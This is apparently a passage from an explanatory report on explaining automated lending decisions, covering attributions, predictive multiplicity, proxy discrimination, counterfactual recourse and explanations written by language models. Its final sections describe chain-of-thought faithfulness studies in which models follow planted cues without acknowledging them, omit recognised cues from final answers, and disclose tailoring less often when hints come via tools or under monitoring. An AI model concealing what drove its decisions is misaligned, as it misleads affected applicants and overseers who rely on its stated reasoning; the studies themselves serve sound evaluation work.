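They also offer a theorem that optimal models with more features never make more normatively wrong decisions on average, but the proof works only for a threshold of 50%. The lender in the earlier example earns €100 on a repaid loan, loses €900 on a default and requires a 90% chance of repayment. If 91% of a group would repay, it approves everyone and is wrong in 9% of cases. If new evidence then splits the group into halves with repayment rates of 97% and 85%, the lender refuses the second half and is wrong in 44% of all cases, mostly because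 it turns away people who would have repaid. Yet its average profit per applicant rises from €10 to €35. More evidence serves the lender's aims, as the argument requires, but it can also lead to more mistaken refusals.

In practice, the lender has no model that includes Ana's contract. She has to argue that the contract raises her chance of repayment enough, and someone at the lender has to judge the argument. This makes the evidence harder to use than a correction, which the lender can enter into the software.

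#### When another good model would have said yes

Developers make choices when they train a model, such as its type, its settings and the random seed that starts the training. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but lead to different decisions for some people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call the set of similarly accurate models a Rashomon set. Predictive multiplicity is different from the result in Thackshanaramana's study, where the decision was the same but the reasons for it differed between models.

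Suppose a lender could have trained 100 equally good models, of which 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her. Only one decision can be epistemically correct. If it is approval, 70 models are wrong about her, and if it is refusal, 30 are. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a lender picking one of these models at random has at least a 30% chance of picking one that is wrong about her. In general,

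P(the chosen model is wrong about her) ≥ min{P(a good model approves her), P(a good model refuses her)}

They count such disagreement as evidence that can justify reversing a decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) similarly notes that decisions become hard to justify on substantive grounds when they depend on which of several equally defensible models a company happened to use. The 30 models give the applicant a reason to think the refusal was partly luck, and no attribution could do that.

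But this doesn't mean the company must reverse its decision. The smaller of the two shares can never exceed one half, so the bound alone can't show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. In the example, most of the good models agree with the lender. The bound also assumes that the lender drew its model at random and that the data are correct. A lender that chose its model because it was slightly more accurate, or easier to explain, can give that as its reason.

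There is also a practical objection. If the lender had to approve everyone whom at least one good model would approve, its lending policy would be laxer than the one it chose. The same reasoning would also put many approvals in doubt, since other good models would have refused those people.

It is also unclear how often the problem arises. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of models that predict reoffending, finds that even when there are many good models, their predictions may largely overlap, so the problem "may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests".

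Agreement between models also does not prove that a decision is right. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) points out that multiplicity concerns whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct. If Ana's job record is wrong, a hundred models may all refuse her because they use the same record.

Disagreement among models therefore seems a good reason to re-examine a case, though not to reverse the decision automatically. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) suggests that disagreement may mark a fundamentally difficult case, where facts outside the file would help most. Freiesleben and colleagues make a similarly modest recommendation, that companies should tell people how far good models disagree about them. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026)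 proposes a "conflict ratio" for each individual that would serve this purpose. A company could instead try to remove the disagreement before deciding. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) adjusts the models' predictions to bring them closer together, weighing lower disagreement against accuracy.

#### Whether people have a right to this evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already entitles people to much of this. On their reading, the right to express a view would let people submit new facts, and the right to an explanation could include letting them test how different inputs would change the decision. They also derive a duty to disclose when equally good models would reach different decisions about the same person. They base this duty partly on recital 71, under which companies should minimise the risk of errors.

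The case for what-if access is fairly strong, since the Court of Justice suggested that a company could explain a score by showing how much different data would have changed the result. It is harder to argue for disclosing multiplicity, because the lender never used the other 99 models.

Companies would object to the cost of training many models and answering every submission, and would worry that what-if queries expose their trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest is meaningless without such evidence. They doubt that a company should automate a decision if it can't provide this evidence.

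### Discrimination without a suspicious factor

The framework deliberately leaves out ethical objections to the lender's aims or methods. Suppose Ana's attribution gave her sex a share of −15. She would have a strong complaint even if the lender would have refused her anyway, because a lender may have no right to consider sex. This is the best case for using attributions to check decisions, since a forbidden factor makes the grounds for a decision illegitimate whether or not the outcome was right.

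But a company can easily keep sex out of the model. Researchers call this "fairness through unawareness". Its obvious weakness, described in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), is that other features can carry the same information and so act as proxies for the protected trait. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples.

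A hypothetical lender approves every applicant without a gap in their employment history and refuses every applicant with one. This rule excludes 50 of the lender's 100 female applicants and 10 of its 100 male applicants. A refused woman receives a letter with a faithful attribution, which assigns the whole refusal to "employment gap". She may well find that reasonable, but she can't see from the letter that the rule excludes five times as many women as men.

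The lender could include sex in the SHAP calculation even though the model doesn't use it. If the software fills in missing features independently, sex gets a share of zero. If it follows the correlations in the data, sex accounts for 10 of the 70 percentage points between the average approval rate and this woman's refusal. The first method attributes nothing to unused features, so it can't show that employment gaps are a proxy for sex. The second shows that the two are correlated, but it would show this even if employment gaps were an excellent and lawful predictor of default.

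*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) separates whether a feature can act as a proxy from whether a model actually uses it. An attribution can help with the second question, because it gives some indication of which features moved the score. Answering the first requires data on how the feature is distributed across groups, which an applicant doesn't have. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) likewise requires both a correlation with the protected class and a causal influence on the output.

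Proxies are even harder to recognise when several features form one together, because each may look innocent by itself, as *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) notes. An attribution makes this worse by splitting the effect among them, so that each share may be too small to appear in a letter. Even specialists struggle to say when a link is strong enough to matter. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, practitioners often rate proxies as low, medium or high, but it is unclear where to set limits that work across demographic groups.

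#### Testing the outcomes

A company or a regulator can get around this difficulty by comparing how the system treats different groups, whatever its reasons. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, describe three common standards:

- Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group.
- Equality of opportunity requires the same approval rate among people who qualify, which in lending means those who would repay.
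- Equality of odds also requires the same approval rate among people who don't qualify.

In the example, the approval rate for women is 56% of the rate for men. Under US anti-discrimination law, a ratio below 80% counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose also that 80% of applicants repay, whatever their sex and whether or not they have a gap. The lender then approves half of the women who would repay and 90% of the men who would. The gap does not predict repayment, and the lender is turning away applicants who would repay, most of them women. No applicant's attribution would show any of this.

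Outcome tests also have limits. If repayment rates really differ between groups, a lender can satisfy demographic parity only by approving some people who fall below its usual standard. Equality of opportunity avoids that problem, but the lender has to know who would have repaid, and it usually doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have. Both tests require data on the protected trait.

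The results also concern the system as a whole, so passing every test wouldn't show that Ana's refusal was right. If the lender failed a test, a woman with an employment gap would have good grounds to challenge the rule, but she would still need to show that the lender would have approved her under a fair one.

### Whether explanations help people find mistakes

Experiments have tested what people actually do with attributions, and the results matter for the human review that several laws require.

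In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice proxies. They asked 350 participants to judge, with a model's help, whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers had deliberately biased the model against women, and it predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women whom participants saw. In one version, participants could see each applicant's gender. In another, they saw the applicant's university, and the model penalised women's colleges. The explanations came directly from the weights of a simple model, so they were faithful to it.

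Participants who saw explanations were more likely to notice the bias when gender was visible, but not when the model relied on applicants' colleges. In both versions, the explanations led them to accept fewer women. Some came to rate the colleges as the model did, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

Before a second round, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model had failed the 80% test, and told some of them which colleges were associated with women. Among people who had explanations and were judging applicants by college, this made decisions fairer but about one percentage point less accurate. Their decisions were still no fairer than those of people who had received neither explanations nor warnings. One participant dismissed the warning because "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

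These participants were not loan officers, and the gender and university data were artificial. Daish and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on parole decisions, in which 48 non-experts saw a chart of the model's possible ethnic bias instead of a list of feature shares. The charts slightly improved fairness compared with the AI's recommendations alone, and also improved performance. This fits the idea that people need information about groups to detect group bias. But the researchers generated the bias figures at random, so the result doesn't show that such charts would work with a real model.

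Professionals might do better with ordinary attributions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Several of the researchers work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. Participants saw a model's score, with or without an explanation from one of eight versions of SHAP, and decided whether each case was risky.

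None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, and none of these differences was statistically significant, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from any one version. Participants were much more likely to make mistakes when the model's score was further from the truth, which is when a useful explanation should have helped them most. With three versions, however, the odds of a participant reporting greater confidence rose by about half. A company that asked its reviewers how sure they felt would therefore be misled about how well its explanations work.

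#### Faithful explanations that people misunderstand

Better attributions may not solve this. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs of a wavy line and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would put each graph in class A or class B. The class depended on whether one stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A coloured overlay marked that stretch, but for some participants the researchers shifted the overlay to make it less accurate. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted another 20 cases without feedback.

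| Overlap between the overlay and the true stretch | Average share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. Faithfulness mattered, since participants with the two least accurate overlays did little better than guessing. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. But even with perfectly placed overlays, many participants stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could name the pattern the AI used. The task was artificial, and most people know more about loans than about wavy lines. That knowledge could help them understand an explanation or lead them to read familiar reasons into it.

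#### Where explanations did help

The clearest cases of explanations helping people come from inspecting images. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked workers at a Siemens factory to find defects in circuit boards and radiologists to find lesions in chest X-rays. All participants saw an AI's score, and one of two randomly assigned groups also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas. The heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and by 4.7 points among the radiologists.

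These experts could check the hint. If a heatmap marks a corner of a circuit board, the worker can look there and see whether a component is missing. A loan officer who reads "no steady job: −30" can check whether Ana has a job, but can't tell from her file whether she will repay. Working with images doesn't guarantee a benefit, though. In a visual reasoning task, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that most of the gain in accuracy came from the AI's prediction, with no significant differences among the extra kinds of support.

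*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that examples helped people more than feature-based explanations did in deciding when to rely on an AI, partly because the examples gave clear signs that a prediction was unreliable.

Feedback on the right answers may matter more than explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies in an earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They compared how well people and AI did together with how well the better of the two did alone. In studies with explanations but no feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. In studies with both, it did 0.30 better, although the margin of error included zero. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any feedback,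 and none varied it experimentally, so the difference could have other causes.

Berger and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: people can learn when to trust an AI if they find out when it was wrong. Loan officers rarely get that chance. They may wait years to learn whether an approved borrower repays, and they will usually never find out that they wrongly refused someone like Ana.

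## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the outcome

Ana can ask what would have got her the loan, even though she may never learn whether the lender was right to refuse her. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that companies tell people what would have changed the outcome of every automated decision, including favourable ones. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 a year, and would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000.

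Counterfactual explanations were proposed to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a different one in future. A company can give a counterfactual without disclosing its model, and the customer needs no technical knowledge to understand the explanation. The proposal went beyond what Wachter and Mittelstadt thought the GDPR required, though the Court of Justice has since suggested counterfactuals as one way to comply.

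### Finding the smallest change

Many changes could turn a refusal into an approval, and an ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. To find one, software keeps the model fixed and looks for the altered record *x′* that minimises

*λ* · (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *f* is the model, *y′* is the target score, and *d* measures the distance between the altered record and the person's own record *x*. The number *λ* sets the penalty for missing the target. The software raises *λ* until the altered record's score is close enough to *y′*.

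Ana needs a score of 60. Suppose that each changed feature adds 1 to the distance:

| Change to Ana's record | Score | Distance | Total if *λ* = 0.001 | Total if *λ* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Low debt | 50 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Steady job | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 90 | 2 | 2.9 | 11 |

The smaller *λ* gives the lowest total to Ana's unchanged record, which doesn't help her, while the larger one gives it to the steady job.

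The result depends heavily on how the software measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data and adding up the results, which tends to produce explanations that change only one or two features. They tested this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One white student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With ordinary squared distances, the software's explanation was that he would have received an average prediction if his grade average had been 8.4, about twice the usual maximum, and his exam score 20.6. With the suggested distance, the explanation left his grade average unchanged and raised his exam score to 34.9.

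For black students, the counterfactuals also included a change of race. One student who scored 28 on the exam would have received an average prediction if they had scored 33.5 and been white. This information is valuable to someone who wants to understand or contest the prediction, but useless as advice. The three aims can therefore call for different counterfactuals.

### Contributing to a score and changing a decision

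Ana's debt accounts for 20 of the 50 lost points in her SHAP explanation, but changing it would not have changed the decision. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) call explanations that highlight such features "reasons without recourse". They propose ranking features by responsiveness, the share of possible changes to one feature that would lead to approval. Ana's job status has a responsiveness of 1 and her debt has 0.

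They measured how common the problem is in three public lending datasets. For each refused applicant, they listed the four features with the largest SHAP values, as a lender might in a refusal letter, and checked whether changing any one of them would have led to approval.

| Dataset | Model | Refused applicants with no route to approval | Those who need two or more changes | SHAP lists on which no feature is enough by itself |
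|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | Logistic regression | 22% | 37% | 77% |
| FICO home-equity loans | Boosted trees | 53% | 22% | 82% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 7% | 18% | 100% |
| German Credit | Boosted trees | 12% | 20% | 99% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 16% | 12% | 47% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Boosted trees | 12% | 13% | 43% |

SHAP didn't cause all of these failures. With logistic regression on the FICO data, 59% of refused applicants could not have won approval by changing any single feature, so no list of reasons could have included one that worked alone. Some of them might have succeeded by changing several of the listed features together. On German Credit, however, most applicants could have won approval by changing one feature, and SHAP's lists almost never included it. People can't change many of the listed features, such as age.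 Removing these helped, but 65% of the lists for the logistic regression still contained no feature that would have worked alone.

Telling people about a feature that could change their outcome can still mislead them if they don't know how far to change it or in which direction. One applicant in a more detailed version of the Give Me Some Credit dataset was using 99% of her available credit. The boosted trees would have approved her at 66% or 50%, but not at 55%. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month and could get the loan only by earning at least $581 less.

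### What the advice takes for granted

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that a counterfactual works as advice only under conditions that companies rarely state. The person must be able to make the change, and it must suit her better than the alternatives. It must not disrupt anything else in her record or life. The model must also still give the outcome the counterfactual predicted once she has made the change.

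Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, deal with impossible changes. Their software looks for the cheapest action *a* that leads to approval:

minimise cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approval and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

The set *A*(*x*) contains only actions open to the person. She can gain a doctorate but can't lose one, and she can't become younger. The software can offer her several options, such as cutting her credit cards from five to three or her debt from $3,250 to $1,000. If no available action would change the decision, the software proves that she has no recourse. A lender can therefore check how many people a model would leave without recourse before using it. The method covers only models that add up weighted features. These models can be easy to read and still leave some people with no way to win approval.

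Excluding race and age from the possible changes produces better advice, but it can also hide their influence on the decision. Barocas and colleagues warn that an applicant might believe she could have changed the outcome when it depended largely on her race. The law students' counterfactuals revealed the model's bias because the software could change race.

#### What a change costs

A lender can't tell from its data which change is easiest for a customer. In one lender's data, $5,000 of extra income may be equivalent to another year in the same job, while in a competitor's the figure is $10,000. The two could then give the same person different advice. Ustun and colleagues measure how hard a change is by how far a person would have to move in the population's ranking for each feature. This makes features comparable, but a move that is easy for most people may be hard for a particular customer.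 She may also have good reasons to ignore the advice, for instance if she needs to change jobs for better health insurance and the lender wants a longer time with one employer.

The lender could ask the applicant about her health, family and plans to tailor its advice, but few people would want a lender to know all that. Or it could list many options and let her choose. Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist this, because enough counterfactuals would let an outsider reconstruct the model.

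If the company presents only one or two counterfactuals, it can pick those that suit it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that tells an applicant how to qualify for a high-interest loan, when other steps would have qualified her for a cheaper one. Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, worry that companies will choose counterfactuals that make their decisions look good, and that nobody outside the company could detect this. They suggest that a neutral body with access to the model produce the explanations instead.

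#### Changes that bring other changes with them

The definition by Wachter and colleagues assumes that everything else stays constant. But someone who takes a better-paid job to raise her income also resets her length of employment to zero. The lender may refuse her again for that reason, and she may not know that length of employment counts.

The side effects of a change can also make approval easier. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that requires a person's salary plus five times her bank balance to reach $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. The usual counterfactuals would be a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of any extra salary, a salary of $85,000 is enough. The raise adds $10,000, and the $3,000 she saves from it counts five times, which adds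 the remaining $15,000.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the easiest action whose full consequences lead to approval, rather than for the nearest approved record. Lenders rarely have the causal model this requires, a set of equations describing how each feature affects the others. As *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, later work proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the complete causal model, though a method that needs only a diagram of which features affect which others can find actions that will probably succeed.

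Wachter and colleagues knowingly treated features as independent because they wanted people to be able to check their files for mistakes, and a mistake in one entry usually has nothing to do with the others. If the lender wrongly recorded that Ana has no job, correcting the entry doesn't change her debt. The assumption works for someone contesting a decision, but not for someone who has to change her circumstances to get a different one.

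### Opposite advice for similar people

People might also expect a lender to give similar advice to similar applicants. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that a lender cannot always do this and also give advice that works.

They treat the explanation for a person with record *x* as an arrow *φ*(*x*), with one number per feature, pointing in the direction she should move. Suppose she can change her record by at most a distance *δ*. The explanation provides recourse if, whenever a record within that distance would give her a good enough outcome, the arrow points towards such a record. In symbols, *φ*(*x*) = *α*(*y* − *x*), where *y* is one of those records and *α* is any positive number. The explanation is robust if the arrow never jumps when her record changes very slightly.

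Suppose a corridor has an exit at each end. People near either end can reach only the nearer exit, and people in the middle can reach both. An arrow that shows each person which way to go must point left at the left end and right at the right end. If the arrow changes gradually along the corridor, it must shrink to zero somewhere in the middle, and a person standing there gets no advice even though she can reach both exits. If it never shrinks to zero, it must flip suddenly at some point, and two people standing side by side there are sent in opposite directions.

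In the researchers' own example, a website rejects a profile picture if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. When the two are equally bright, a user could fix the picture by making the background either lighter or darker. Gradient methods gave every pixel in such a picture a value of zero, and LIME and SHAP didn't help the user either.

By the theorem, for any reasonable way of measuring what people want, some model will force a choice between recourse and robustness, though not every model does. If a lender approves anyone whose weighted sum is high enough, there is only one boundary to cross, and nearest counterfactuals are both useful and robust. With more complicated models, counterfactuals still provide recourse, and therefore their advice sometimes flips after a small change in the applicant's data. Smooth methods such as integrated gradients sometimes fail to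 provide recourse.

Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first, which seems right, since two people with similar records can both succeed even if they get opposite advice. The harm is greater when one person's advice reverses because her record has drifted while she was following it. A second letter could then tell her to undo the changes she has made. Fokkema and colleagues suggest telling people about all the available ways to change the outcome, which would avoid this problem but also reveal more of the model.

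### Advice that stops working

Most changes that a counterfactual explanation suggests take time. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old who needs to raise her bank balance from $4,000 to $14,000 to get a loan and expects to save $5,000 a year. She will be 34 when she reapplies, and if the model uses age, $14,000 may no longer be enough. The lender may also have retrained its model by then.

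Lenders retrain their models when the economy or their customers change, including when customers follow advice about how to get approved. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A rejected applicant who is advised to change either one could get the degree or, much more easily, use a tool that generates GitHub activity every day. If many people use the tool, activity will no longer indicate skill. The retrained model will then give it no weight and reject the people who followed the advice this way.

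In simulations based on data about college students' grades, researchers retrained a model on data in which a third of the people had followed advice from ordinary counterfactual explanations. The acceptance rate among people who followed the advice fell by nearly 80%. It did not fall when the advice was limited to things that cause good grades. The simulations probably exaggerate the danger, because the researchers deliberately made superficial changes easier than those that cause good grades and assumed that everyone would follow the advice.

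Advice that works at first can also stop working once enough people follow it. In another of their examples, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, so the company accepts all of them. It tells rejected applicants to get a degree, but these people tend to lack independence, an unrecorded quality that the job also requires, so only about 18% of them are qualified even with the degree. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who already had one.

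An applicant who follows the advice can still be refused, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a lender has money for 50 loans and exactly 50 applicants score 60 or more. If 30 of the people it refused raise their scores to 60, there are 80 candidates for the 50 loans. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes giving people a target above the old cut-off to allow for this, and choosing which applicants to advise. In experiments, personal targets could get more people accepted than a common target, but they required more effort from those who followed the advice. A lender with a duty to explain every refusal could hardly withhold advice from some applicants to improve others' chances.

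Researchers have also developed methods for finding advice that still works after the model changes. *RecourseBench* (2026) tried to reproduce the published results of two of them, ROAR and SNS. Its results were within 15% of the published figures for 36 of 72 ROAR measurements and 17 of 36 SNS measurements. ROAR's success rates generally matched, and the biggest differences were in how much effort people would need to follow the advice. These methods may well help, but a lender shouldn't rely on the published figures.

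### A higher score without a better chance of repaying

A model can predict well from features that have no influence on repayment. Suppose people with steady jobs repay more often mainly because they are careful with money. Ana would then get a higher score by taking a job, but her chance of repaying would hardly change. If the wages enable people to repay, the job would improve both. The lender can't use its model's accuracy on past borrowers to tell which case is true.

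König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, which changes the model's decision, from improvement, which changes the real outcome the model is meant to predict. They describe advice that brings only acceptance as a recommendation to fool the predictor. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. They show how to train a model that accounts for how people react to its advice, and report that this reduces the incentive to game the lender. Both their method and ICR need causal knowledge, so they share the practical difficulty of Karimi and colleagues' method.

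König, Fokkema and colleagues advise companies to recommend only actions that improve a person's qualifications. That makes sense for advice, but it can conflict with the duty to explain. If one more credit card would have got an applicant the loan, a lender that mentions only her income is hiding a revealing fact about its model. The lender could disclose the fact and add that it doesn't recommend acting on it, although some applicants surely would. It would be better for the lender to stop using any feature it is embarrassed to explain, even if the model's predictions become slightly worse.

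### Whether the company has promised anything

Read literally, a counterfactual is a statement about the past. Ana's lender would have approved her if she had had a steady job when it scored her, but that doesn't commit it to approving her next year if she has one. She may still spend the year trying to get one. Wachter and colleagues suggested that a company could freeze its model for the people concerned, or agree by contract to approve anyone who meets the terms within a set period. Barocas and colleagues describe this as an argument that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, but the original wording is weaker than that.

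There is a good case for holding companies to their advice. The lender chooses what to recommend and knows when it plans to retrain the model, while the applicant loses out if the advice fails. But a lender bound by last year's advice might have to lend during a recession to people it now expects to default, which would hurt those borrowers too. It would also have to honour advice that people had followed only nominally, for instance by opening dummy accounts. A binding promise would therefore give lenders a strong reason to recommend only changes that really make repayment more likely.

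A limited promise seems fairest. Ana's lender could promise to approve her if she finds a steady job within twelve months and the rest of her file gets no worse. If it won't, it should tell her that the advice may go out of date and when it next expects to change the model.

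## Explanations written by language models

Companies can now use a language model to write explanations such as the lender's letter to Ana. If the language model only puts another model's attribution into prose, the company can compare the explanation with the attribution. If the language model makes or recommends the decision itself and also generates the reasons for it, the company can check those reasons only by testing how the model behaves.

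### Turning attributions into prose

Several of the legal experts whom State and colleagues consulted found SHAP charts confusing, and one suggested plain text. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a system that writes such text for credit decisions. They trained an ensemble on public data covering 32,581 loan applications and combined its SHAP and LIME attributions. They then gave the four most important factors, with their signs, to a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters. In the case they audited, the text presented three of the four factors as raising the applicant's risk, although the attributions showed them lowering it, so an applicant who relied on the text might try to change things that had counted in her favour.

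Pratama and Tseng link the mistake to unstable attributions. For example, income raised the estimated risk for about half of the applicants they examined and lowered it for the rest. But this variation is expected, since some applicants earn a lot and others little. It also doesn't explain why the text contradicted the signs given in the language model's instructions. One case with such a small model is weak evidence about larger ones, but it does show that a company can't rely on careful instructions alone.

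A company can check the text before sending it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a check for three kinds of error: a wrong rank (the order of importance), a wrong sign (whether a factor helped or hurt) and a wrong value (the person's own data). One language model extracts the ranks, signs and values from the text, a simple program compares them with the SHAP table, and another language model corrects the text. In the best case, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds of checking and correction reduced the number of unfaithful texts by 90%.

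This check assumes the SHAP table is correct, so any fault in the table carries over into the text. It can also miss false conclusions that the language model draws from correct numbers. For example, a letter could report Ana's SHAP values correctly and then wrongly promise that clearing her debt would get her the loan.

### True reasons that lead to another refusal

The same problem arises when a language model explains a decision made by fixed rules. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are over the limit and it owns a suitable home, and either fact alone rules it out. A language model with access to the rules mentioned only the assets. That reason is true, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will still be refused because of the home.

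Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, including rules for food assistance, student aid and access to computer systems. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited, but not what the person had asked for, could reverse the refusal. When several reasons applied, an explanation that gave only one could pass only if that reason shared a fact with every other reason. This was almost never the case in six of the seven rule sets.

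The five strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed in 92% to 99% of cases when asked for a short note on refusals with several possible reasons. The smallest models passed in 23% to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, the strongest models averaged 84%. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped all the weaker models. Asking what the person should change made almost no difference for the three small models given that instruction.

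The standard for passing is also lenient, because the explanation needn't state which change would work. In a further test, 13 models wrote directly to the applicant, and software applied the exact changes they proposed. The advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

A company that has a second language model review its letters should choose the review question carefully. When Arunkumar V asked three models whether the reasons in an explanation were correct, they approved 84% to 89% of the explanations, and their ratings hardly distinguished those that passed from those that failed. When he asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna rated a passing explanation above a failing one 97% of the time. A company that owns the rules can do better still by computing all the reasons itself and using the language model only for the wording. Three small models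 that received the full list of reasons passed in 95% of cases on average.

### Testing a model's own reasons

When a language model makes the decision, there is no table or list of rules to compare its reasons with. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer, but it isn't a record of the calculation and may leave out something else that influenced the answer. Researchers test for such omissions by planting a cue:

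1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A".
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer.
4. They count how often its reasoning acknowledges the cue.

If 200 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the cue in 50 of them, the rate is 25%.

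Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 planted cues such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The cues swayed the models, but the explanations didn't mention them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of cue on models trained to reason at length. When a cue changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. These figures are low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models acknowledge cues much more often than other models.

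Young ran the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1. The rates varied from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted them better than its size. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised, though a final answer may also omit the cue because it is shorter. A customer would normally see only the final answer.

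Whether a model's reasoning discloses the influence of a cue also depends on how the cue reaches the model. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models hints about a user's preferences, such as political views, and measured how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to them. All 15 models recorded this less often when the hint came from a document or another tool's output than when it was in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. The gap between messages and tool outputs ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it. If the pattern holds for lending, a model's reasoning would be less likely to disclose that it tailored a decision to an applicant's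 details, because those details usually reach the model in a file.

#### Incomplete or unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that these tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A short text can't contain everything that happens in a large network, so it may omit a cue and still describe part of the process correctly. They substituted three dots for chains of thought that had failed the test. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the text had affected answers even though it didn't mention the cue.

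The researchers also let models try repeatedly. If a model leaves out a cue only to save space, some attempts should mention it. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one model's chance of mentioning it at least once rose to almost 90% over 16 attempts. When the cue was hidden in the formatting or in the question's metadata, extra attempts hardly helped.

The distinction matters to developers who want to know whether a chain of thought is worth reading, but less to someone who has been refused. If a fact about her changed the decision, a letter that leaves out that fact omits what she most needs to know, even if everything in the letter is true. Such a letter would also be hard to defend under Colorado's draft rules, which require the principal reasons.

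#### Changing the stated reason

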